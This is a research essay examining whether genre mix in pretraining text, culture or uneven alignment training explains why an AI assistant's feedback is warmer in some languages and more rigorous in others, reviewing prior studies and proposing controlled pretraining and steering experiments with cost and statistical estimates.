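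Reddit text also changed RoBERTa's social score more than news did, by an average of 1.60 points compared with 0.64. The average change in the economic score was less than a point for both sources. Reddit's larger effect on the social score could be an effect of genre on values, but it could easily come from differences in topic or political slant instead. People on Reddit may discuss social issues more than newspapers do, and the left- and right-leaning forums may have been further apart politically than the newspapers. Even the centrist corpora differ in topic, since the Reddit one came from forums that aren't about politics.

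Feng and colleagues also found that BERT and its relatives, which were trained partly on books, were more socially conservative than the GPT models. They suggest that older books are more conservative than modern web text. If so, the difference may come from the text's age rather than its genre.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the Nature study that Osmonbekov describes, is newer and used a much larger model, Llama 2. The researchers gave it extra pretraining on media coordinated by the Chinese state. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese prompts about China's politics were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The effect carried over to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems.

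This is strong evidence that a small amount of pretraining text can change the opinions a model expresses. For comparison, Waight and colleagues found that 3.1 million documents, about 1.6% of the Chinese part of a public corpus, matched state media. But state media tells readers directly what to think of the government, while a tax manual contains only hints of its author's values.

Correlations between training data and models are weaker evidence. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the positions of three model families on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the positions in their training text. The average correlation was 0.88, and it was already high in most of the base models. But the positions in the four pretraining corpora correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model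 would probably have matched a corpus it was not trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues stress that they did not establish a cause, and they did not sort the documents by genre.

Looking inside base models doesn't settle the question either. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that base models already represent five moral concerns, including care and authority, as separate directions in their internal activity, and that post-training rearranges these directions rather than creating them. But the genre hypothesis is about which values a model favors, and a model can represent a value without favoring it. For example, it has to represent cruelty to predict what a villain will say next.

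Style is also hard to separate from values when tracing a reply to its sources. Farid and colleagues matched phrases in moral judgments by OLMo 2, a model with public training data, to phrases in that data. They caution that a large share of matches from the later stages of training may show where the model learned to word its reasoning, rather than where it acquired the moral knowledge. Similarly, a Russian reply could share many phrases with business reports even if the model had learned from other text to ask for evidence.

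*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that preference training handles style and tone well but can't readily overcome value biases from pretraining, which suggests that style and values may come from different stages of training. If that also holds for genre, post-training could make a model's Hindi and Russian sound alike while the model still mentions flaws more often in one language than in the other. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, however, fine-tuning quickly changed the positions their models took, which suggests that post-training can change values too.

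Even if genres carried only style, they could still affect values indirectly. A genre mix with more friendly writing might make a model's tone warmer, and the results of Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warmer tone can make a model less accurate. Their fine-tuning raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points. If a different genre mix changed the tone a fifth as much, and errors rose in proportion, the error rate would rise by about 1.5 points. Few users would notice that in a single conversation, but the effect could be larger when a user is sad or mistaken.

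## Why genre, culture and alignment are hard to separate

Slovenia and North Macedonia each have roughly two million people, but income per person in Slovenia is almost twice as high. When Ljubešić and Kuzman crawled both countries' websites with the same tools, they collected about 2.2 billion tokens of Slovenian and 0.6 billion of Macedonian. Promotional pages made up 23% of the Slovenian texts and less than 10% of the Macedonian ones.

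The Slovenian corpus is larger than the Macedonian one, has a larger share of sales pages, and reflects the norms of a richer society. If a model trained on both were more rigorous in Slovenian, then genre, culture and alignment training could each explain the difference.

### How the causes are connected

Wealth probably affects genre, culture and alignment. Besides changing the genre mix, it tends to increase the amount of text per person, which could make alignment training more effective. Developers also have more reason to invest in alignment for languages whose speakers pay for subscriptions.

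Institutions and habits also affect what gets written in a language. Where engineers and lawyers work in English, many reports and contracts are never written in the local language. If people in a culture prefer to criticize in private, they may post fewer reviews, which changes the genre mix, and write gentler ones, which changes the norms within the genre.

Across the seven South Slavic corpora, income per person correlated at 0.94 with the share of promotional texts, 0.86 with the share of legal texts and −0.90 with the share of news. Ljubešić and Kuzman call their hypothesis about economic development very preliminary. Because there are only seven languages, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.94 correlation is wide, from about 0.63 to 0.99.

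Correlations like these can make a factor with no effect look important. Suppose that the amount of text in a language has a correlation of 0.8 with Claude's rigor and 0.9 with the share of professional writing, and that professional writing has no effect on rigor. Its share would still have a correlation of about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with rigor. Among twenty languages, a correlation above about 0.44 is statistically significant, so a researcher who looked only at genre would find strong evidence for the wrong cause. If genre were the real cause, a researcher who looked only at the amount of text could make the same kind of mistake.

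### The dispute over Google Books

Researchers who use word counts to study social history have already faced this problem. Google publishes yearly counts of words and short phrases from millions of books. Solovyev (2024), in *Using the Google Books Ngram Corpus to Study Social Evolution*, reports that more than 5,000 publications mention these data. In many of these publications, researchers treat a trend in words as a trend in society, for example by linking the decline of "obliged" to the growth of cities.

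*Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) showed that scientific texts took up a growing share of the corpus's English books during the twentieth century. "Figure", capitalized as in a caption, overtook "figure" in the 1960s. Opening and closing parentheses were the two symbols that contributed most to the change in word frequencies between the 1950s and the 1980s. Other researchers had noticed that mentions of any given year faded faster than they used to. Pechenick and colleagues thought scientists' citation habits were a likelier reason than the one those researchers gave, that society was forgetting the past more quickly.

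Even the genre labels were unreliable. The 2009 collection of English fiction contained so much medical literature that "patients" was among the words whose frequency rose most between the 1950s and the 1980s. Only the 2012 version was largely free of scientific writing.

In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* (July 2021), Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues counted phrases such as "I am a" and "everyone thinks" in more than 14 million books in English, Spanish and German. Therapists had chosen the phrases as signs of distorted thinking (as in "I am a failure"). The phrases became much more common from about 1980 in English and Spanish, and from 2007 in German. Bollen and colleagues suggested that whole societies might be showing signs of depression and anxiety. They knew that technical writing had grown, but that growth should have made such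 personal phrases rarer.

Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021), in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, blamed a different change in the mix. *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021), a post on the scholars' blog Broadstreet, explains the argument. Google added older books to the collection by scanning them in libraries, and newer ones through agreements with publishers. When the source changed around 2000, the share of fiction rose sharply. Characters in novels say "I am a" more often than legal writers do, so the phrase could become more common in the corpus even if nobody's thinking had changed.

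Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) replied in *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language* that their phrases were only about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall. They estimated that the growth of fiction would have raised the phrases' frequency by 16% between 1980 and 2019, much less than the rise they had found. They also subtracted the fiction counts from the English data, and the curve hardly changed.

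This is a good answer to the claim that fiction alone caused the surge, but a weaker one to the broader worry about composition, because removing fiction doesn't hold the rest of the mix constant. If publishers supplied more memoirs and self-help books than libraries had, the phrases would still have become more common. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as DeDeo points out in *Using big data to track major shifts in human cognition*, Google has never made the detailed composition public. Solovyev says that Google greatly improved the corpus in its second and third versions, but Bollen and Schmidt disagree about the third.

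DeDeo was commenting on a related study by Scheffer and colleagues, which is closer to the subject of warmth and rigor. They applied dimensionality reduction to common words in books and interpreted one of the resulting scales as running from intuition to rationality. Language Log's *Language meets literature; rationality vs. experience; fiction vis-à-vis nonfiction* lists "mother", "comfortable" and "smell" among the words at one end, and "committee", "annual" and "jurisdiction" among those at the other. The scale could equally be interpreted as running from novels to official reports.

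Around 1980, Scheffer's rationality words outnumbered the intuition words by about three to one, and by 2020 they were about equally common. The change appeared in both fiction and nonfiction, so a shift in the mix of the two can't fully explain it. But DeDeo found only partial support in newspapers. The ratio peaked in the 1950s in *The Guardian* and declined only weakly after the 1980s in two local American papers. He also suggests that, in the extreme case, choosing "conclude" over "imagine" may be only a difference of style, like choosing "beef" over "cow".

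The warmth-to-rigor axis that Anthropic used is less likely to simply measure genre, because it is based on labels for values rather than on words. But genre would still affect the axis if the labeler mistook a report-like tone for rigor.

The comparison with Google Books is limited because genre mix is a source of error there, but in a language model it is a possible cause of the behavior being measured. If a change in the mix of books explains the surge in distorted phrases, the surge is not evidence of a change in how people think. But Claude's rigor in Russian is real even if genre mix explains it, and the person with the business plan still gets a tougher review. Anthropic also measured replies rather than training text and controlled for task and topic, so differences in the mix of conversations should distort its results less than the mix of books distorted Bollen's.

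### Splitting a gap between two languages

With genre labels, researchers can compare languages as if they had the same genre mix. *Comparable CLASSLA web corpora of South Slavic languages* (Ljubešić and Kuzman, 2023) recommends this for its corpora. An invented example with two languages, H and R, shows how this works.

| | H | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal share of text | 70% | 30% |
| Warm wording in personal text | 80% | 70% |
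| Professional share of text | 30% | 70% |
| Warm wording in professional text | 30% | 20% |
| Warm wording overall | 65% | 35% |

The overall figure for H is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%, and the same calculation gives 35% for R. If both languages had equal amounts of personal and professional text, the figures for warm wording would be 55% in H and 45% in R, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to 10. The mix therefore accounts for 20 points of the original gap, and differences within genres account for the other 10.

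For any number of genres, with $\pi_g$ as the share of genre $g$ and $w_g$ as its share of warm wording, the gap is

$$\sum_g (\pi_g^H - \pi_g^R)\,\bar{w}_g \;+\; \sum_g \bar{\pi}_g\,(w_g^H - w_g^R),$$

where a bar means the average of the two languages. The first sum is the part due to mix, and the second is the part due to differences within genres.

The example is unusually tidy because H is 10 points warmer in both genres. Suppose instead that warm wording in R is 60% in personal text and 30% in professional text. The languages now differ only in personal text, and the overall gap is 26 points. How much of it comes from the mix depends on which shares the researcher gives to both languages:

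| Shares given to both languages | Due to mix | Due to differences within genres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those of H | 12 points | 14 points |
| Equal | 16 points | 10 points |
| Those of R | 20 points | 6 points |

Depending on how a researcher analyzes the same texts, the genre mix explains somewhat less than half of the gap or more than three quarters of it. None of these choices of analysis is wrong, so a researcher should report results from more than one.

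### What reweighting can't settle

Even a clear split between mix and manner wouldn't separate genre from culture. Suppose H has so much personal writing because its speakers like to share family news online. A researcher interested in culture would count the 20 points in the original example as an effect of culture acting through the genre mix. A developer would count them as an effect of genre, because adding professional text would remove them regardless of what caused the mix. If H instead lacks professional text because its speakers work in English, the 20 points have more to do with the job market than with any norm about warmth.

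The genres also have to mean the same thing in both languages. People might use a "business letter" mostly to demand payment in one language and mostly to maintain a relationship in another. Li and Dunn (2022), in *Corpus Similarity Measures Remain Robust Across Diverse Languages*, compared tweets, web pages and Wikipedia articles in 39 languages and found that simple frequency-based measures distinguished the three kinds of text well. But they made each comparison within one language, so the results don't show that a Hindi web page serves the same purpose as a Russian one. They also note that web pages include unlabeled kinds of text, such as forum posts and comments on news articles, which may be more distinct in some languages than in others.

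A broad genre label can hide a difference in mix. Suppose professional writing consists of customer letters and manuals, and in both languages 50% of the letters and 10% of the manuals are warm. If letters make up half of the professional texts in H and a quarter in R, then 30% of professional writing is warm in H and 20% in R, as in the original example. The apparent difference within a genre is then a difference in the mix of letters and manuals. But if researchers divide genres too finely, they could turn almost any cultural difference into a difference in genre mix, for example by treating "letters that begin by asking after the family" as a separate genre.

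Some genres barely exist in some languages. Only one of the 161 Hindi pages that Laippala and colleagues labeled was a discussion, compared with 6.5% of the crawled English pages. Reweighting the Hindi sample to the English mix would make that page count about ten times as much, and the estimated warmth of Hindi overall would change by 6.5 percentage points depending on whether that page was warm. A bigger sample would solve this problem for a rare genre, but not for a missing one, such as research articles in a language whose scientists publish only in English.

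These calculations all describe the training text, and the gap in a model's replies may split differently between genre mix and differences within genres. If the chat format makes the genre clear, most of the 20 points due to mix could disappear from the replies while the 10 points within genres remained. Genre mix would then explain two thirds of the gap in the training text but almost none of the gap users see.

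Farid and colleagues provide some evidence that differences in training text don't carry over directly into a model's reasoning. They traced more than 26,000 moral judgments to matching passages in training data and found that the passages' corpus type, training stage and cultural origin all varied with the language of the reply. These correspond loosely to genre, alignment training and culture, so all three possible causes varied at once. However, a different model's reasoning was broadly similar across languages. Only about 3% of the wording in the traced replies matched the training data, so the tracing doesn't show where most of each reply came from.

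### Too few languages

Anthropic's twenty languages provide only twenty cases for working out why languages differ, however many conversations it samples. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, used 86,400 dilemmas about Chinese social values, but in only six languages. They found that models' preferences varied with the language, in ways that depended on the model, but six languages are very few for explaining that variation.

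Adding models from other developers doesn't easily fix this. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports that American and Chinese models reflected the values of the countries where they were developed, while the prompt's language generally made no significant difference. Developers use different corpora and post-training, so studying their models together would add new differences in the causes that researchers want to separate.

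A regression, which estimates the effect of each cause while holding the others fixed, shows how little twenty languages can reveal. With all variables measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the estimated effect of cause $j$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - R^2}{(n - k - 1)(1 - R_j^2)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of languages, $k$ is the number of causes, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in rigor that the causes explain together, and $R_j^2$ is how much of cause $j$ the other causes predict. Suppose that the three causes explain half of the variation. If they were unrelated, the standard error would be about 0.18. If each pair had a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 0.46, and the 95% margin of error would be almost ±1. Even if a one-standard-deviation increase in professional writing raised rigor by 0.9 standard deviations, a huge effect, the researcher might not be able to distinguish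 it from zero. Getting the standard error back down to 0.18 would take about 113 languages, more than the 104 for which Oepen and colleagues have released genre labels.

Measurement error could also favor the wrong cause. Tokens are easy to count, but genre shares depend on an imperfect classifier, and nobody has a good score for how a community gives criticism. When causes are strongly correlated, a regression tends to give too much credit to the one measured most accurately, so the amount of text could look like the main cause just because it is the easiest to count.

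The twenty languages are also not independent. English and Dutch are closely related, and many of their speakers live in rich countries with similar institutions, so finding the same pattern in both is weaker evidence than finding it in two unrelated languages. If the twenty fell into five groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would estimate an average only about as precisely as eight independent languages.

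Languages in one model also affect each other through transfer. Suppose that professional writing makes up 70% of the English text and 30% of the text in each of two other languages. The model has plenty of text in the first language and takes only a tenth of its style there from English. It has little text in the second and takes half of its style from English. This is equivalent to learning from text that is 34% professional in the first language and 50% professional in the second, even though the two languages have the same genre mix. In a regression, the difference would appear to come from the amount of text, although the extra professional style came from English reports and manuals. If weaker alignment training also made the model warmer in the second language, the two effects could cancel out, and a comparison of the languages would show neither.

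## Experiments that could separate them

Genre, culture and alignment training vary together across existing languages, but researchers who build their own training text can vary them one at a time. A decisive experiment would start with four models, each pretrained on equal amounts of English and Hindi text. These two languages are a good test case because Claude is near opposite ends of the warmth-to-rigor axis in them.

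### Twelve conditions

The text in each language would be either mostly professional or mostly personal, with perhaps 80% of one and 20% of the other:

| | Hindi mostly professional | Hindi mostly personal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English mostly professional | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| English mostly personal | Model 3 | Model 4 |

The researchers would keep one copy of each model as a base model, align a second in English only, and align a third in both languages, for a total of twelve conditions.

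Model 2 has the genre mix that the genre hypothesis attributes to Claude's training text, with more professional writing in English and more personal writing in Hindi. Model 3 has the opposite mix. If genre is the main cause, model 3 should be warmer in English than in Hindi. We would not expect this reversal if the main cause were culture or uneven alignment.

The hardest part would be keeping topics the same across genres, because contracts are often about rent and deliveries, while messages to friends are often about quarrels and holidays. The researchers would need to match texts by topic, such as a surgeon's article and a patient's forum post about the same knee operation. They would have to discard professional text with no personal counterpart, such as most tax law, so each corpus would be somewhat less typical of its genre. They should also use the same mix of narrower genres in both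 languages, because "professional" could otherwise mean manuals in English and news in Hindi.

Finding enough personal writing in Hindi could be difficult too. If each language gets 50 billion tokens, a mostly personal Hindi corpus needs 40 billion tokens of it. Myntti and colleagues cite evidence that repeating text up to four times does little harm, so 10 billion distinct tokens might be enough. The researchers would then have to repeat text equally often in the training data for all four models.

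The copy aligned in both languages should be trained on Hindi examples translated from the English ones and checked by native speakers. If Hindi speakers wrote new examples, post-training would also teach the model their norms, and the experiment would again mix the effects of alignment and culture. The copy aligned only in English should go through its examples twice, so that it gets as much training as the other copy.

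### What each view predicts

Suppose the warmth of a model's replies in language $L$ is

$$W_L = c_L + g\,G_L + t\,G_{L'},$$

where $G_L$ is 1 if the text in that language is mostly personal and 0 if it is mostly professional, and $L'$ is the model's other language. The number $g$ is the effect of a language's own genre mix, and $t$ is the effect that carries over from the other language. The term $c_L$ contains cultural content and anything else specific to the language. The gap between Hindi and English is then

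$$W_H - W_E = (c_H - c_E) + (g - t)(G_H - G_E).$$

If $c_H$ is 10 points higher than $c_E$, $g$ is 20 points, and $t$ is 5 points, then Hindi is 10 points warmer than English in models 1 and 4, where the genres match. It is 25 points warmer in model 2 and 5 points colder in model 3.

| View | Gap in the base models | After alignment in English only | After alignment in both languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
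| Genre mix | Follows the genres and reverses in model 3 | Still follows the genres | Smaller, but still follows the genres |
| Culture | Hindi warmer by a similar amount in all four | Hindi still warmer in all four | Hindi still warmer in all four |
| Alignment | No consistent gap | Hindi warmer in all four, if rigor transfers poorly | Little or no gap |

The result would probably be a mixture, and the experiment could measure how much of the genre effect remains after post-training. If switching the Hindi text from professional to personal raised warmth in Hindi by 20 points in the base models, 12 points after alignment in English, and 3 points after alignment in both languages, then alignment in English would have left 60% of the effect and alignment in both languages would have left 15%.

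A difference between $c_H$ and $c_E$ is weaker evidence for culture, because it also includes the effects of grammar and any difference in how people or programs judge the two languages. Training an extra model on Hindi text translated from the English corpus could help, because that model would learn Hindi mostly with the norms of English speakers. If its Hindi were no longer warmer than its English, the norms in the original Hindi text would be the likely cause of the original warmth.

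### What to measure

Every model would answer the same requests in both languages, which would rule out differences between users as an explanation. The requests could include several hundred short business plans, half of them with a planted flaw, such as a sales forecast based on one busy Saturday.

Native speakers would rate the warmth of the replies without knowing which model wrote them. To find the effect of the Hindi genre mix, the researchers would compare Hindi replies from models 1 and 2. If the same people rate both sets, a lenient standard cancels out. Only the comparison between languages needs a common standard, because Hindi and English speakers may judge warmth differently. Bilingual raters could help provide one.

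The researchers should also record the model's decisions, including whether it mentions the flaw, what grade it gives the plan and whether it advises the owner to borrow. The sound plans are necessary because a model that objected to every plan would catch every flaw. Suppose one model objects to 80% of the flawed plans and 70% of the sound ones, while another objects to 60% and 10%. The second model catches fewer flaws but is much better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. If personal Hindi text made replies warmer but left these decisions unchanged, genre would have affected only style.

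Rating many thousands of replies by hand is slow, so a language model would have to produce most of the labels. Those labels are worth checking because a model's accuracy can vary by language. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) reports that when models judged values in different languages, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 varied by 26 percentage points from its best language to its worst, compared with under 12 points for Claude Opus 4.6. A detailed rubric narrowed the range for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 16 points to 11.

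Translating replies from English to Hindi and from Hindi to English can separate the labeler's bias from warmth lost in translation, which a test in only one direction can't do. Suppose the labeler adds $b$ points of warmth to anything in Hindi and translation removes $d$ points in either direction. English replies then change by $b - d$ when translated into Hindi, and Hindi replies change by $-b - d$ when translated into English. If the English replies gain 4 points and the Hindi replies lose 10, $b$ is 7 and $d$ is 3.

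### Cost and scale

Myntti and colleagues used 10,752 GPU hours to train each of their 1.71-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Oepen and colleagues report about 3,000 GPU hours for a 2.15-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens with the same supercomputer. Each of the computer's graphics cards contains two processors, which Myntti and colleagues counted separately, so some of the difference may come from how the hours were counted. At these rates, pretraining the four models would take about 12,000 to 43,000 GPU hours. Post-training would add fairly little, since it uses far less text.

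The researchers should train each model at least three times with different random seeds, which set its initial weights and the order of its training text. This raises the total to between 36,000 and 129,000 GPU hours, or about $72,000 to $258,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The extra runs are worth the money. If changing the seed typically moves a model's average warmth by 0.1 standard deviations (σ), three runs per corpus give a margin of error of at least 0.11σ for the effect of the Hindi genre mix, however many replies each model writes. A thousand independent replies per model would add an error of only about 0.03σ to each average, so beyond that point, extra runs improve the estimate more than extra replies do.

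Models of this size couldn't settle the question for Claude. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens may be able to find only the most obvious flaws in a business plan, so it could fail to criticize because it missed the flaws, not because it had learned to be encouraging. It would also have been trained on less than 1% as much text as the open models that Nieth and colleagues compared, and might have learned only roughly how a consultant differs from a friend. A larger model could follow the request's cues more closely, which would weaken the effect of the genre mix, or it could pick up subtler values from each genre, which would strengthen the effect.

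Training the four models at two or three sizes would show whether the effect grows or shrinks with scale. A positive result would establish only that genre mix can cause a gap like Claude's, but whether it did so in Claude would still depend on the contents of Anthropic's corpus.

### Two experiments that come close

Researchers have already trained matched multilingual models, though not to study genre. For *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and Dutch. They wanted to know whether the second language changes how a model represents English concepts. For example, a bilingual model might place "wedding dress" at a different point between red and white than an English-only model does.

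Two separately trained models store concepts in different internal coordinates, so the researchers first lined the models up using 3,000 common English words. They then compared the positions of 1,000 other concepts on 50 scales, such as white to red and individual to collective. English-only models with different seeds also disagree somewhat, and the researchers subtracted that ordinary disagreement:

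$$\Delta = D(\text{English-only}, \text{bilingual}) - \bar{D}(\text{English-only}, \text{English-only}).$$

A value above zero means the second language made more difference than a change of seed. Across the eight languages, the median was 0.16 when both models were trained on the same amount of English and 0.53 when they were trained for the same total number of steps. It was still above zero, at 0.18 and 0.32, when the models shared no English documents. So neither a smaller amount of English nor different English documents can explain the effect.

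This makes it more plausible that the genres of Hindi text could affect a model's English, which is the effect $t$ in the formula. But each added language brought its own grammar, cultural content and genre mix, and the study doesn't show which of them mattered. It also measured internal activity rather than replies, used about 100 million tokens instead of 100 billion, and ran only one seed for each bilingual condition.

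Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, varied the makeup of the corpus directly. They trained four 177.6-million-parameter models on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 90% to 20% across the models, and the other languages split the rest equally. They trained four smaller models on simple children's stories translated into all five languages, so the content was the same in each. They also trained one model without any English.

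A transcoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by how evenly it was active across the five languages, from 0 (active in only one) to 1 (equally active in all). In the larger models, the middle layers had the most features shared across languages, however much English was in the training text. The model trained without English had the same pattern. The smaller models, with only four layers, did not, so experiments on very small models could underestimate how much style crosses between languages.

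English manuals could influence Hindi replies through the shared layers, which is a good reason to vary the English genres as well as the Hindi ones. The study also found that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, often cut Arabic words into small fragments, even though it had learned from equal amounts of each language. The model's early layers then had to reassemble them. If something similar happened in Hindi, it could lower the quality of the Hindi replies in all twelve conditions of the experiment. This effect would largely cancel out when comparing Hindi replies with each other, but not when comparing them with English replies.

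### Base models and their tuned versions

A test that needs much less compute is to compare the base and post-trained versions of an existing open model in several languages. If the base model leans toward warmth in Hindi and rigor in Russian, alignment training can't be the whole cause of the gap. But genre and culture could each explain this lean, so the test can't separate them. The wording of the prompts also matters, because the model may write a report in every language if the prompt opens like one.

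Post-training can greatly change the size of an effect. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measures how much personas change models' answers before and after post-training. Depending on the pair of models compared, the average effect after post-training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model. In one open model, OLMo-3, fine-tuning strengthened 157 of 171 combinations of persona attribute and task but weakened the differences between genders in all three tasks. The effects generally kept their direction. If language effects behave similarly, researchers could use a base model to predict in which language the post-trained model's answers will be warmer, but not by how much.

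Differences between kinds of text may shrink more consistently. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compares continuations of stories from *The New Yorker* and two other collections. The human versions differed clearly in style, but a post-trained model's were much more alike. If the same happened to feedback, a large gap in the base model could mostly disappear from the assistant.

Some developers also release checkpoints, copies of a model saved during pretraining, which could show when a gap appears. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 to follow the internal directions associated with personas, such as an evil one. These directions emerged early in pretraining and stayed stable. Researchers could similarly look for a direction associated with warmth and measure it in each language. An early gap would count against an explanation based only on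 alignment, but again it could come from genre or culture.

### More pretraining on one genre

Researchers can also continue pretraining a finished base model on a single genre. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, did something close to this in English. They made eleven versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training each on about 68.6 million more tokens from a different mix of sources. One mix was legal opinions, another was classic literature, and a third combined business emails with technical forums. They gave each version a personality questionnaire of about 1,000 items, scored from 1 to 5.

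The differences were small. Agreeableness, the trait closest to warmth, was 3.07 in the original model, 2.86 in the legal version and 3.14 in a version trained on scientific and mathematical text. If each of the five traits had about 200 items, the difference between the legal and scientific versions is roughly twice its standard error. That is weak evidence of a real difference, because these were the lowest and highest of eleven scores. The version trained on business emails and forums scored 3.08, almost the same as the original.

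Wang and colleagues conclude that features of the training text cause the personality traits, and give commands as an example of a feature that raises extraversion. Their results don't support this well. The mathematical text had by far the most commands, but the model trained on it scored 2.99 on extraversion, below the original's 3.33. All eleven versions were less extraverted than the original, so the extra training itself may have lowered the score. A control version trained on more of the original mix would have shown whether it did.

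A better test of the genre hypothesis would be to continue pretraining three copies of a multilingual model, one on professional Hindi, one on personal Hindi and one on more of the usual Hindi mix, with the topics matched. Researchers would then align all three and measure the feedback they give. This would cost far less than pretraining from scratch, so the model could be large enough to understand a business plan. But Tice and colleagues found that text at the end of pretraining can have an unusually large effect, so the test might exaggerate the influence of the average genre mix.

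### Naming the genre

By the mixture formula, differences in genre mix should stop mattering if researchers tell the model which genre to use.

One way to do this is to label documents during pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained with each document's web address placed before its text. The researchers removed the addresses for the last 10% of training so that the models would also work without them. Adding a suitable address to a prompt, even an invented one, could then steer a model's behavior. Scrambled addresses also helped, which suggests that addresses are useful mainly because they group documents from the same source.

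Researchers could instead use genre labels and ask the model for feedback in Hindi and English under the same label. If the gap nearly disappeared, the genre mix would account for most of it. If it stayed the same, the difference would lie within genres, as the cultural explanation predicts.

However, adding labels might change the effect they are supposed to measure. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages with known rules and found that labels can make a model worse at inferring the kind of document from a short context. This is a problem because the genre mix should matter most for short, vague requests. Models may also make less use of a genre label than of a web address. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary models trained on 100 billion, but labels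 for topic and format did not noticeably speed up training.

The easiest version requires no training. A researcher can ask Claude for "a formal written review" or "a message to a friend" in each language and see whether the gap between languages shrinks. Any detailed instruction leaves less room for languages to differ, so the researcher should also test an equally specific instruction that leaves the genre open, such as a limit of four paragraphs. If both instructions shrink the gap equally, the test provides little evidence about genre.

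A gap that remains after the instruction is also ambiguous. People may expect more praise in a formal review in Hindi than in English, which would be a cultural difference, or the model may have been trained on too few formal Hindi reviews to write one well. For an open model, counting such reviews in a public corpus could help distinguish these explanations.

### Steering formality from inside

The slang features that Kialy and colleagues found in Google's Gemma 2 offer a way to change a reply's style without changing the request. At each step of writing, the researchers added a fixed direction to the model's internal activity,

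$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the average direction of ten features shared by English, Hebrew and Russian, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. They tried strengths from −150, toward formal language, to +100, toward slang. In the six other languages they tested, including Hindi, the average formality score fell from 0.55 to 0.25 over this range, where 1 is very formal.

The control was far from precise. Steering strength and formality had a correlation of −0.51 in Russian and −0.43 in Hindi, so strength explained about a quarter of the variation in Russian and less than a fifth in Hindi. About a tenth of the steered texts changed language, mostly to English. The scores came from GPT-4o mini and agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.62), and the researchers did not compare them with human ratings in Hindi.

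Researchers could use this method to make a model's Hindi and Russian feedback equally formal and count how often the replies in each language mention a planted flaw. If the counts also became equal, the model would seem to link formality with criticism, as the genre hypothesis requires. If only the tone changed, formality would be a poor explanation for the difference in rigor. Neither result would show which training text taught the model any such link. Claude's Arabic replies could be both formal and warm, so warmth is not the same as informality, and a direction for warmth would be a better target.

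### Tracing replies to training text

Farid and colleagues matched OLMo-2's moral judgments to its training data and found that the sources differed between languages. For dilemmas that people had judged in each language, 72 to 78% of the retrieved documents for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish came from a large web crawl, compared with 18% for Russian. More of the Russian matches came from later stages of training.

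The contrast between Hindi and Russian may have a simpler explanation than the genre hypothesis. OLMo-2 learned mainly from English, and its crawl may have contained little Russian. To find out, the researchers could search the crawl for phrases from Russian recipes or weather reports. If these also matched only 18% of the time, the figure would reflect the available Russian text rather than moral reasoning. Testing the genre hypothesis would also require sorting the matches by genre, because the crawl contains manuals, forums and news.

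A match shows that a phrase was available, not that the model learned it from that document. The model could have learned to criticize forecasts from English text that shares no words with a Russian reply. Farid and colleagues say that the matches don't establish what caused a judgment. Verbatim overlap was only about 3% in English, and it was almost the same in correct and incorrect judgments, so copying more text did not make the model's answers better.

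Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how a model's prediction of a reply would change if developers removed one document and trained the model again. The usual formula for the influence of document $z$ on reply $r$ is

$$I(z, r) = \nabla L(r)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ describes how training on the document would adjust the model's parameters, and $\nabla L(r)$ does the same for the reply. The score is high when the two adjustments are similar. The matrix $H$ accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. Because the formula doesn't compare words, it could in principle connect a Russian reply with an English manual.

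Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such estimates against retraining. They removed all the text they could find with a certain grammatical construction or fact, trained a model without it, and identified what only the model trained on the full data had learned. They then tested whether influence functions pointed to the removed text. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences in their largest grammar experiment, the share with the right property reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for words like "himself", even though an ordinary word search found the sentences with "himself" every time. For facts, the share was at most 35%.

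Many of the other high-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Values probably depend on even more indirect evidence, since few documents state that accuracy matters more than encouragement. Researchers could score each document's influence on a rigorous reply, subtract its influence on a warm reply with the same facts, and add up the differences by genre. They could also follow *Concept Influence* (2026), which measures influence on a chosen behavior.

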